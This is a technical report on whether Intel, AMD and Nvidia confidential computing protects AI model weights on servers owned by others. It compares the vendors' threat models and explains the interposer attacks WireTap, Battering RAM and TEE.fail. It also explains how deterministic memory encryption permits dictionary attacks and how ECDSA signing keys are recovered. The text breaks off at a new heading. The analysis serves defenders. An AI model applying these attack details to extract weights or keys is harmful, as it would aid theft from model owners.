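# Physical attacks that Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude from confidential computing, and what this means for AI model weights on foreign-operated servers

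## How confidential computing protects model weights on someone else's server

Confidential computing is a way to run software on a computer without letting the computer's owner see the data it handles. It matters most in cloud computing, where customers rent machines from a company and have to trust that company with everything the machines work on. Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing networks, but not data in use. A processor can't multiply numbers it can't read, so data and models have to sit decrypted in memory while the machine works on them, as Nvidia points out in *Confidential Computing for AI*. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the readable copy inside hardware that the owner's software cannot look into. The hardware encrypts most of what it sends out.

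A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the AI model. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights can be stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere in the server.

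Developers of the strongest models have mostly protected the weights by running them on servers they trust and selling access over the internet. But Nvidia's *Introduction* to a 2026 design for protected servers describes companies that prefer to process sensitive data on machines they control and want to stop paying per request. The weights then have to be sent to a server run by someone else, the host operator, which is the organisation that runs the data center and controls its servers. It may be a cloud company, a bank with its own machine room, or a data center firm in another country. Nvidia calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk that model providers face.

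### The protected area inside the processor

Protection starts with the server's main processor, the CPU, usually made by Intel or AMD. One server typically runs several virtual machines, each a complete computer in software with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides memory and processor time among them. On an ordinary server, the host operator controls the hypervisor, which can read all the data in every virtual machine. The AI developer Cohere writes in its *Security Model* that the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless confidential computing is in place.

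A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes that ability away. It is an isolated area that the processor creates, and the host's software cannot read the memory inside it. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine running in a TEE. Intel's technology for CVMs is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) uses public documents and source code to explain how TDX protects a confidential virtual machine (CVM). When a CVM starts, the processor generates a random key for it, and the key never leaves the hardware. The CVM's data is unencrypted inside the processor package. The processor encrypts each small block as it writes it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back, so the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory, carries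 only ciphertext for the CVM's private data. Host software that tries to use a CVM's key triggers an error, and host software that reads the CVM's memory some other way gets zeros instead of the encrypted bytes. AMD's design also gives each virtual machine its own key, which a small security processor on the chip manages. SEV-SNP adds a table of who owns each page of memory, so that the hypervisor can't overwrite or swap the pages undetected.

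### The path of the weights through the server

Suppose a developer ships a model to a server it does not own, with the weights encrypted on disk. Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a chapter of the design that Nvidia last updated in June 2026, allows the weights to be stored in the CVM's own disk image, on separate encrypted storage, or on a file service that the CVM contacts after startup. Ordinary disk encryption would protect the weights from a thief who took the drive, but not from the host operator, who on an ordinary server controls both the operating system that decrypts the file and the key. Under confidential computing, only the CVM receives the decryption key, after a check described next.

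Once the CVM has the key, it decrypts the weights into its own memory, the first place where they are readable. The TEE prevents the host's software from reading them there. Without it, anyone who controlled the hypervisor could copy them.

Next, the weights travel to the GPUs, the chips that do nearly all of the calculation. They go over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the devices plugged into the server. On an ordinary machine, the data passes through memory that the host can read, and it crosses the connector unencrypted, so an engineer with a PCIe analyser can record it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe such analysers as common tools for debugging new chips in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

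Confidential computing closes both leaks with one mechanism. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the Nvidia driver inside the CVM encrypts the data again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a "bounce buffer", an unprotected region of memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. The cipher, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, uses a new starting number for each message, so the same data sent twice looks different in transit. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends count messages, so replaying a recorded one fails. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the hardware can instead encrypt the PCIe link itself and avoid the extra copying, if the CPU supports the same standard.

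Once in the GPU, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia stacks beside the GPU chip in the same package. On an ordinary server, the host can read that memory through the PCIe connection. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the protection on the H100, a GPU of the earlier Hopper generation. The GPU can block all direct reads and writes from outside to a large share of its memory, 90 percent in the paper's example. It also erases its memory before passing it to another user. These measures block access by software, but the GPU does not encrypt HBM while it works, so the weights are stored there unencrypted.

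A large model needs several GPUs at once, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, but it also carries weights when software copies them from one GPU to another. The wires run outside the GPU packages, where an attacker could attach a probe. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVLink traffic stays unencrypted on Hopper servers running in the protected eight-GPU mode, while Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. With the Rubin generation, Nvidia extends the protected area to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

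These protections don't slow a server much, so speed is a poor reason to leave them off. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Nvidia measured a drop in output of between 1.0 and 7.5 percent when it turned them on in a Blackwell system running a model with 397 billion weights.

The entire path depends on the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues write that Nvidia's GPU protection "cannot operate independently" and needs a CVM under TDX or AMD's equivalent. In the documentation of its attestation service, Intel likewise describes the GPU's side as relying on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the secure channel between them. The model key arrives in the CVM, the weights first become readable there, and the driver holds the shared PCIe keys there, so someone who can read the CVM's memory doesn't need to attack the GPU.

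### Attestation, or how the owner decides to release the key

The owner of the weights may be on a different continent from the server. Before handing over a decryption key, the owner needs evidence that a real TEE, not a program imitating one, is running the software they approved. Attestation provides this evidence through a report, signed by the hardware, that shows a remote party which chip, firmware and software are running. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes roughly the following procedure.

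1. The weight owner builds the disk image for the CVM, encrypts the weights, and deposits the key with a key-release service, together with a policy on which hardware and software may receive it.
2. The host operator starts a CVM from that image on a suitably configured server. As the software loads, the hardware takes fingerprints of it.
3. A verifier, the program that applies the owner's policy, sends the CVM a random number that it has never used before.
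4. Software inside the CVM collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, with the random number bound into it. An old report, saved from a better day, won't pass.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the approved values. It rejects outdated firmware, security features that somebody has switched off, and credentials that the manufacturer has revoked.
6. If everything matches, the service sends the model key through an encrypted channel into the CVM, which can then decrypt the weights.

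The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, short values that change completely if the input changes at all. For software that loads after the CVM has started, TDX keeps a running hash in a register, as Cheng and colleagues describe:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and the double bar means the two items are joined end to end. The register cannot be set back to an earlier value, so nothing loaded later can erase the evidence of a tampered component.

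On an Intel machine, the processor first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A small Intel-signed program, the Quoting Enclave, then verifies the report and signs it with a secret key called the attestation key. Outsiders can check the signature through a chain of certificates leading back to Intel. The GPU has a similar chain that leads back to Nvidia. It starts from an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues found that a GPU report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia.

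Those keys must stay secret, because a thief who extracted one could sign a report certifying that an unprotected machine is secure. The reports identify a chip and its software, but they do not describe the room the server is in or record who has opened its case.

### Three attackers

Whether these protections are sufficient depends on the attacker. A vendor states in its threat model which attackers and attacks a product defends against (in scope) and which it does not (out of scope). For model weights on a hosted server, it helps to distinguish three attackers.

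A remote intruder breaks in over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. Even an intruder who takes over the hypervisor gains little, because a TEE is designed to assume the hypervisor is hostile. The software inside the CVM is a better target. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable model-serving code within the CVM among the things that confidential computing doesn't fix, and a bug there could expose the weights despite the hardware protections.

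A dishonest administrator working for the host operator has full control of the server's software but never touches the hardware. Gu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can, among other things, read the host's memory, change the GPU's security settings, load altered firmware onto it, and move it from one virtual machine to another. The protections already described counter each of these. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, attestation exposes changed settings, and erasing memory protects the data when the GPU is moved. According to Nvidia, people with privileged access should be unable to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". The administrator can still switch the machine off, which interrupts the service but reveals nothing.

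An owner with physical possession of the server can open the case, remove or add parts, and work on the machine in private for as long as it takes. The typical tool is an interposer, a small circuit that sits between two components and records or changes the signals passing between them. A PCIe analyser does this at the GPU's connector, and a circuit under a memory module can do it on the memory bus. An interposer bypasses the processor's access rules, so only encryption protects the data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each place some or all attacks of this kind outside their threat models.

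The administrator and the owner at the bench can be the same party, since a host operator that has only ever used the software controls can later pull a server out of its rack. Nvidia now also supports Confidential Bare Metal, an arrangement in which an AI lab runs all the software on a dedicated machine, including the hypervisor, and the infrastructure's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. The lab then has to trust its own administrators, but someone else still owns the machine and the building it is in.

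This is the attacker that matters for the most dangerous models. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends confidential computing for weights that need protection from state-backed thieves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions include protection against physical attack. The question is whether a foreign host operator with physical possession of the servers running a frontier model could extract the weights using the attacks that Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude, and if so, which safeguards would stop it.

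## What Intel, AMD and Nvidia say they do and do not protect against

Intel, AMD and Nvidia each publish a threat model, but none keeps it in a single document. Intel has spread its statements over two editions of a white paper, a technical paper on memory encryption and several short security announcements. AMD wrote its main statement in January 2020 and responds to new attacks by referring back to it. Nvidia covers the subject in a few bullet points in two white papers on its GPUs. The three companies agree about hostile software but differ on whether to protect against a person who puts a probe on the memory bus. AMD calls this an advanced attack and excludes it, while Nvidia calls it a basic one and promises to stop it.

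### Attacks that all three treat alike

Protection against software is broad and has grown over time. When AMD introduced its first encrypted virtual machines in 2016, it assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", meaning it might have bugs but would not attack its guests. *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020), the white paper on the current technology, drops that assumption. It treats the hypervisor, the device drivers, the other virtual machines and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) as malicious and possibly working together. Under these conditions, AMD requires that if a CVM writes the value A to a memory location, a later read must return A or raise an error.

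Intel takes much the same position in its first white paper on TDX. In a diagram, it separates the parts of a server that a CVM has to trust, chiefly the processor and some Intel-signed software, from those it does not, which include the hypervisor, the BIOS, attached devices and the "platform admin". Intel adds that a customer can leave the operators of the cloud platform out of the circle of trust. This promise matters for model weights because the operator controls the building as well as the software.

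None of the companies promises that a CVM will keep running. A host has to be able to stop any virtual machine, or a misbehaving guest could take over the server. Intel and AMD therefore exclude denial of service by the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude it for Nvidia's GPUs, giving the examples of cutting a CVM's network access or a GPU's power. The keys that protect the CVM and the GPU are temporary and disappear when either one shuts down. AMD also excludes several side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or from a program's memory access pattern. It expects programmers to write sensitive code, such as encryption libraries, to avoid these leaks.

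Intel and AMD both protect against physical theft of the memory. In a cold boot attack, the thief cuts the power, moves the memory modules to another machine before their contents fade, and reads them there. Because the memory is encrypted, the thief gets only ciphertext. AMD calls this kind of attack "offline" analysis and promises no physical protection beyond it. Intel's promises beyond that point have changed over the years.

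### Intel before and after the interposer attacks

In its first TDX white paper, Intel claims to secure data against "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". For attackers with physical access to memory, Intel says TDX "augments defense" against offline analysis and active attacks on the memory interface, including "capturing, modifying, relocating, splicing, and aliasing memory contents". Relocating means moving ciphertext to a different address, and splicing means joining pieces of different ciphertexts. The one attack Intel clearly excludes is replay, in which someone physically puts back an old copy of memory.

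Intel's claim was broad, even with its hedged verb, because it included capturing memory contents, which an interposer does merely by recording traffic on the memory bus. The claim about modification depended on a checksum, which in this first design was a 28-bit tag that the processor computed for each block of memory with a secret key. If someone altered a block, the check would fail when the CVM next read it. Replay passes the check because the attacker restores an old block together with its old, valid tag.

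Intel kept the list word for word in a later edition of the paper, but servers could now also run TDX in a "logical integrity" mode. This mode drops the tag and keeps a one-bit mark that shows whether a block belongs to a CVM. Intel says it prevents access by host software only. In this mode the processor cannot detect physical modification, although the paper's introduction still claimed a defence against it.

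The same edition contains Intel's fullest description of a physical attacker. The "hardware adversary" is an insider at the cloud provider, such as a technician, who tries to extract a customer's secrets "by hooking into system interfaces (DDR bus)". DDR is the standard type of server memory, so Intel is describing a person with an interposer. Intel warns that TDX "does not prevent all types of hardware attacks", but its table of common attacks lists the extraction of plaintext by hardware means as mitigated. The only hardware attack marked as unmitigated was replay (putting back old data) within a single CVM, so a customer who relied on the table would have concluded that the technician could not read any data.

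In 2025, researchers showed that the technician could read some of it. Two teams used interposers to attack SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, on servers with DDR4 memory, in attacks called WireTap and Battering RAM. The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, the newer generation, with TEE.fail, which also worked on CVMs. Intel replied to WireTap that its memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. In its 28 October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that a passive interposer can match ciphertext to plaintext, for data with few possible values, on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6. Intel adds that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of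 scope statement" about such attacks, and the announcement contains no fix.

A month later, Intel (2025) published *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, in which it rates protections "yes", "partial" or "no". Against software attacks, Intel rates confidentiality, integrity and replay protection "yes" in both logical and cryptographic modes. Against physical attacks, it rates confidentiality "partial" and replay protection "no" in both modes. It rates integrity against physical attacks "no" in logical mode and "partial" in cryptographic mode, which keeps the tag.

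Intel explains in a note that "partial" means the encryption protects data only from "adversaries that can only see ciphertext once". Someone who steals the memory modules sees the ciphertext once, but someone with an interposer on a running server can watch it for months. Intel concedes that such a person can build a dictionary for each block, because the same data at the same address always encrypts the same way. Weights change little once a program has loaded them, so the weakness matters most for data that software keeps rewriting, such as the intermediate values of a computation that uses a secret key.

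The paper also describes a defence against aliasing. Before TDX starts, the server's firmware checks a set of known-good memory configurations for different addresses that lead to the same place in memory. Intel (2026) updated the paper's definitions of the encryption keys in April but left every rating unchanged. The ratings are a retreat from the earlier table, or at least a correction of it. They are also more candid than anything in the AMD and Nvidia white papers.

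### AMD and the attacker who only listens

AMD discusses physical access in one paragraph of the 2020 paper. It writes that its technology can block certain physical attacks, such as cold boot, but that "on-line DRAM integrity attacks" are out of scope. DRAM is the type of chip on the memory modules, and AMD's example of such an attack is "attacking the DDR bus while the VM is actively running". Table 1 of the paper compares the threats that three generations of AMD's technology address, and only two of its rows concern physical attacks. One covers offline analysis, such as cold boot, and the other covers "active DRAM corruption", such as manipulating the DDR bus while the virtual machine runs.

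Neither row describes a person who records the traffic without changing it. AMD defines an integrity attack as one that leaves values in memory that differ from what the virtual machine intended, and reading memory does not change its values. On confidentiality, AMD states without qualification that an attacker who lacks the key cannot decipher a virtual machine's data in memory. It lists its own chip and the virtual machine as trusted, and all other software and attached devices as untrusted, but it puts the memory modules in neither group.

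The gap became important with TEE.fail. AMD's bulletin AMD-SB-3040, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (28 October 2025), describes an attack on "the confidentiality of encrypted data during runtime". AMD plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

AMD's reading has some support. "Attacking the DDR bus" is broad enough to include eavesdropping, although the word "integrity" in the same sentence suggests a narrower meaning. AMD had also used broader language in public. Singh (2021), in *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP*, a set of AMD slides for developers, listed "Advanced Physical Attacks" among the exclusions and explained them as "Attacking voltage/data buses while system is running". That covers passive reading, as well as attacks that disturb a chip's power supply.

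However, the 2020 table that the bulletin cites doesn't contain the exclusion AMD attributes to it. The bulletin's wording is also too broad, because excluding all physical attacks would exclude cold boot, which AMD claims in the same 2020 paper that it can block. A customer who had read only that paper could reasonably have believed that passive reading was covered.

AMD has a better case for excluding aliasing attacks. Its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (AMD-SB-3024, 30 September 2025) concerns attackers who have both physical access to a motherboard and privileged control of its software. Researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham had reported that such attackers could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of CVMs. AMD does not name the attack, but the description fits Battering RAM, which uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD again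 plans no mitigations and cites Table 1, but this time the row on active corruption fits, because the attacker interferes with the memory of a running machine.

Readers can still misunderstand Table 1, because AMD lists "memory aliasing" there as an attack that SEV-SNP protects against. AMD means a hypervisor mapping two of a guest's pages to one page of physical memory, which SEV-SNP prevents with a table of page owners. An interposer creates the alias outside the processor, where the table of page owners has no effect.

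Whichever way one reads the 2020 paper, the bulletins settle the practical point. AMD does not plan to repair leaks through the memory bus.

### Nvidia's promise about memory it does not encrypt

Nvidia's threat model is the shortest of the three and claims the most protection. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The August 2025 edition (Nertney and Mandakolathur), which covers Hopper and Blackwell, repeats both entries. Neither edition defines the two terms.

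Nvidia's list of goals comes closest to defining a basic physical attack. Under that heading, Nvidia promises in both editions that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data". Nvidia therefore counts an interposer on the memory bus as a basic attack, whereas AMD described attacks on that same bus as "very complex" in 2020 and as advanced in 2021.

Nvidia can support its promise about PCIe with its own engineering, since the fresh starting number in each message keeps an eavesdropper from building a dictionary of repeated ciphertext. Its promise about DDR depends on other companies. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that data in the CVM's host memory "is encrypted and secured with facilities provided by the CPU vendors". In August 2025, Nvidia could still have cited Intel's table, which listed the extraction of plaintext by hardware means as mitigated. By the end of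 October, Intel and AMD had both declared interposer attacks out of scope, so neither CPU vendor supported Nvidia's promise about DDR against them. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*, the researchers said they could also use the extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection.

In 2023, Nertney named PCIe and NVLink as physical connections that someone could use to read a customer's data, but the 2025 passage mentions only PCIe. Both editions state that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. This seems to conflict with the 2025 edition's description of Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where NVLink traffic stays unencrypted.

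Nvidia also loosened its requirement for AMD processors. In 2023, it required SEV-SNP. Its 2025 paper requires only SEV and recommends SEV-SNP, although it elsewhere describes confidential computing as relying on SEV-SNP or TDX. Under plain SEV, AMD assumes that the hypervisor is not malicious, which is a poor assumption when the host operator may want to steal the weights.

Nvidia worded the threat model for its 2026 server design more carefully, and its promise there covers only "normal platform control". Fitting an interposer under a memory module goes beyond that, so TEE.fail does not contradict the promise.

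### How the exclusions reach customers

An engineer who sets up a CVM may never open a threat model. The Linux kernel documentation's page *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says that TDX protects virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks". It explains in detail how to load and update Intel's software but mentions no exceptions for physical attacks. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis that examines whether TEEs live up to their usual promise, summarizes that promise in its abstract: TEEs lock out even the infrastructure's operator, and "physical attacks are prevented by memory encryption".

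The vendors use similar language when they aren't listing exclusions. The AMD slides that exclude attacks on a running data bus also recommend SEV-SNP for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an industry effort to keep data safe even from "a 'super user' with direct access to the memory". Only readers who know the threat models have reason to read these phrases as referring to software.

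News reports on TEE.fail mentioned the exclusions, but usually after describing what the technology was for. SecurityWeek wrote that TEEs are meant to protect data even from malicious insiders, then reported that Intel and AMD consider attacks requiring physical access out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) ended its article with the two companies' replies. It also quoted the researchers as saying they had carried out the attack with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding switched on. That feature keeps the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but does not stop a probe on the bus from doing so.

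The security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the vendors' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He granted that the attacks need physical access, but replied that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He argued that TEEs exist to separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. They fail to do this if the party running the chip can defeat the protection with a circuit board.

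Intel can credibly say it never promised protection against physical replay, and AMD can say the same about tampering with a live memory bus. The vendors have a much weaker case on passive reading, which WireTap and TEE.fail use.

### Why the vendors leave these attacks out

AMD justified the exclusion in 2020 by saying that attacks on a live memory bus are very complex and require "a significant level of local access and resources". But the equipment has turned out to be cheap. eSecurity Planet puts the cost of Battering RAM at under $50 and that of WireTap at roughly $1,000, including a logic analyser to record the signals. SecurityWeek reported that the TEE.fail interposer costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts and that the researchers have released the schematics.

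An outsider would still have to get into a data center and work on a server without anyone noticing. AMD's argument is therefore reasonable for a customer of a well-run cloud company who is worried about burglars, but it does not address the risk of an attack by the company itself.

According to Intel's papers, using the cryptographic tag makes a server less reliable. Intel stores the tag in the spare memory that servers use for error-correcting codes, which repair bits that flip by accident. This takes no extra bandwidth, but it leaves less room for error correction. A host that runs thousands of servers may well prefer the mode without the tag.

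To protect against dictionaries, Intel suggests that software add random bits to sensitive data that has few possible values. It warns that if the bits are added just once, they only make the dictionary bigger. Changing them on every write works better but needs additional storage. According to The Hacker News, the TEE.fail researchers also recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive.

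Part of the explanation is the amount of memory that TEEs now protect. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how TEEs moved from small protected areas on PC-type hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors, with significant changes to the underlying hardware. Any extra protection for each block of memory adds more overhead when it has to cover all the memory of a large server.

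The physical exclusions are trade-offs between security, reliability and cost that a vendor could decide differently, whereas no vendor could ever lift the exclusion for denial of service. Intel, for example, already raises its integrity rating from "no" to "partial" for customers who accept weaker error correction.

### What a threat model commits a vendor to

A threat model defines which failures the vendor will take responsibility for fixing. In both of its 2025 bulletins, AMD credits the researchers, does not dispute their findings and plans no mitigations. When a vendor calls an attack "out of scope", it is declining that responsibility, so customers can't infer that the attack is difficult or that it fails.

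Intel treats some attacks that require physical access as in scope and fixes the flaws behind them. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced the extraction of an SGX key, the "Global Wrapping Key", from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) replied in April that the researcher had physical access to the test machines, which lacked the latest updates and a recommended write protection. It added that the work relied on vulnerabilities dating back to 2017, for which it had already issued mitigations. For repeated ciphertext on the memory bus, however, Intel has offered advice to programmers and a statement about scope.

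The vendors don't guarantee protection even against attacks they count as in scope. AMD states at the front of its 2020 paper that readers must interpret each description of the technology "as a goal", and Intel's notices include the sentence "No product or component can be absolutely secure". In-scope protections can also fail in practice, as Nvidia's promise about DDR interposers shows.

Intel's protection also depends on how the host has set up the server, because it is weaker in logical mode than in cryptographic mode. Intel explains in the later edition of its white paper that attestation certificates reflect which mode is on. A weight owner can therefore check the mode remotely and refuse to send the model key to a server in logical mode. Requiring cryptographic mode helps only against altered memory, because Intel rates both modes the same on physical reading and on replay.

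The table below shows what each company says about the main attacks. "Covered" means the company claims to protect against the attack, and "excluded" means it says it does not.

| Attack | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software reads or alters a CVM's memory | Covered | Covered | Covered on the GPU; relies on the CPU for the CVM |
| Host shuts the CVM down | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
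| Theft and offline reading of memory modules | Covered | Covered | Leaves host memory to the CPU makers |
| Passive reading of the memory bus on a running server | "Partial", and only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once; interposer attacks out of scope (2025) | Excluded in the October 2025 bulletin; no matching row in the 2020 table | Promises that DDR interposers cannot leak data, but leaves the encryption to the CPU makers |
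| Physical alteration of memory on a running server | "No" in logical mode, "partial" in cryptographic mode | Excluded (2020) | Leaves host memory to the CPU makers |
| Physical replay of old memory contents | "No" in both modes | Excluded (2020) | Covered on PCIe; leaves host memory to the CPU makers |
| Physical memory aliasing | Defence claimed in the white papers; interposer attacks out of scope (2025) | Excluded (September 2025) | Leaves host memory to the CPU makers |
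| Interposer on PCIe | Device traffic passes through memory that TDX leaves open to the host | The CVM must encrypt its own traffic | Covered |
| Probe on NVLink | Does not apply | Does not apply | Encrypted on Blackwell, unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode |
| Interference with a chip's power supply | Not rated in the memory-protection papers | Excluded (2021 slides) | Not named; "sophisticated" attacks excluded without a definition |

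## Reading encrypted memory from the bus

An attacker who taps the memory bus only to read it doesn't interrupt the CVM, cause a checksum failure or change the attestation report. The attacker sees only ciphertext. The attacks demonstrated so far work without breaking the cipher, because the processor encrypts the same data the same way every time.

### How the processor encrypts memory

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules in lines of 64 bytes. AES, the standard cipher that Intel and AMD both use here, works on 16 bytes at a time, so the processor splits each line into four blocks and encrypts them separately. Intel applies AES in a mode called XTS, which makes the result depend on where in memory the block sits. Before and after the encryption, the processor combines the block with a "tweak", a 16-byte value that it gets by encrypting the block's physical address under a second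 key. In symbols:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the readable block (the plaintext), C is the ciphertext, E is AES under the secret key, and T is the tweak. The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same value restores the original bits, so the processor can recover P by recomputing T from the address and reversing the steps, without ever having to store T.

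AMD uses the same construction with a 128-bit key (AMD, 2022). Since the second generation of AMD's EPYC server chips, the processor has also generated a random value at each boot and mixed it into the tweak.

The key never crosses the bus, and AMD notes that even an adversary with both the ciphertext and the matching plaintext can't work out the key.

### Why repetition gives data away

Because of the tweak, zeros stored at two different addresses produce ciphertexts that look unrelated, so an eavesdropper can't pick out every empty stretch of memory at a glance. But the encryption is deterministic, because nothing in the formula changes with time. Until the CVM shuts down and its key disappears, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

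The encrypted channel to the GPU avoids the problem by using a new starting number for each message. This adds little overhead because messages arrive in order and both ends can count them. But a program can write to memory blocks in any order and any number of times, so the processor would have to keep a counter for every block or line and look it up on every access. A server with a terabyte of protected memory has about 17 billion lines.

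*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that Intel's original SGX, built for PCs, resisted this kind of attack because it used a tweak that varied on every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al.) describes the deterministic scheme on servers as a step back that Intel took to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

AMD's guidance gives a simple example of how an eavesdropper can use repeated ciphertext. Suppose the attacker knows that a virtual machine stores the value 0 at some location at a certain moment, and records the ciphertext. Whenever the same ciphertext appears at that location again, the location holds 0 again. With enough known values, the attacker can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext at that address to plaintext without the key.

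Even an attacker who knows none of the values can tell when a program's write leaves a value unchanged, because the ciphertext stays the same. The pattern of which locations change, and when, can help the attacker guess what software is running.

### One changing byte against 32 weights

A dictionary's usefulness depends on how many different values a block can take. Suppose a program keeps a one-byte value in a block whose other 15 bytes never change. The block then has 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of the byte. If the values come up at random, an observer needs about 1,570 writes on average to see them all. The observer must then work out which ciphertext stands for which value, for instance by watching the program handle data the observer already knows.

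A larger secret can accidentally have the same weakness if it is stored across two blocks. AMD describes an 8-byte secret, which has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, with only its first byte in the first block. If the rest of that block stays constant, the block again has only 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of that byte.

Developers often compress model weights to 4 bits each to save memory, and a 16-byte block holds 32 such weights. Each weight has 16 possible values, so the block has up to 16<sup>32</sup>, or 2<sup>128</sup>, possible contents. Real weights aren't uniformly random, which makes the effective number smaller, but even 3 bits of unpredictability per weight would leave about 2<sup>96</sup> possibilities, far too many to try.

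| What varies within the 16-byte block | Possible ciphertexts at one address |
|---|---|
| One byte | 256 |
| Two bytes | 65,536 |
| Four bytes | About 4.3 billion |
| 32 weights with 3 unpredictable bits each | 2<sup>96</sup>, about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 32 weights with 4 unpredictable bits each | 2<sup>128</sup>, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

A dictionary of four billion entries would fit on a laptop. For the last row, an observer who recorded a billion new entries every second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to complete the dictionary. Because of the tweak, each dictionary works at only one address. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, or about 31 billion blocks, and each block would need a separate dictionary.

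Weights hardly change after loading, so the eavesdropper keeps seeing the same ciphertext and learns only that the weights haven't changed. Intel's "partial" rating for confidentiality against physical attacks is therefore less alarming for weights than it sounds.

A dictionary is as useless against a 256-bit cryptographic key in memory as it is against weights, because the key fills two blocks with random bits, but the key can leak when a program starts to use it.

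### How a key leaks while a program uses it

Intel signs attestation reports with ECDSA, a common method of signing data. For every signature, the program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by k. To save time, it usually computes a small table of multiples of that point in advance, splits k into short pieces, and fetches the table entry that matches each piece.

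If each piece is 4 bits long, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k has 64 pieces. The entries are long numbers that look random, but a dictionary is practical because there are only 16 of them. Chuang and colleagues describe building a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, observing the entry that the program picks, and looking it up in the dictionary. Each match reveals one piece of k, so the attacker makes 64 choices among 16 candidates instead of one choice among 2<sup>256</sup>.

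With k in hand, the signing key d follows from the equation that defines the signature:

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is a hash of the signed message, n is a fixed public number, and the division is modulo n. Anyone with the message and its signature has everything on the right except k, so one signature is enough to compute the key once k is known. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a single signing operation.

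Some leaks don't require a dictionary. Programmers of cryptographic software have long defended against timing attacks with "constant-time" code, which takes the same time and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. Such code can still leak a key to someone who can see the ciphertexts. In AMD's example, the code swaps two values in memory if the next bit of the key is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. It writes to both locations either way, but the ciphertexts change only if the swap happens, so an observer can recover the key bit by bit.

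The weight owner's service sends the model key to the CVM over an encrypted channel. To set up such a channel, the CVM normally has to compute with a private key, which makes that key useful to someone who wants the weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key of this type, used for agreeing on a shared secret, from a running SGX program on the blockchain network Secret, and it gave them the network's master key. They attacked a blockchain, but a CVM setting up an encrypted channel does a similar kind of calculation.

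### Copying what a model does

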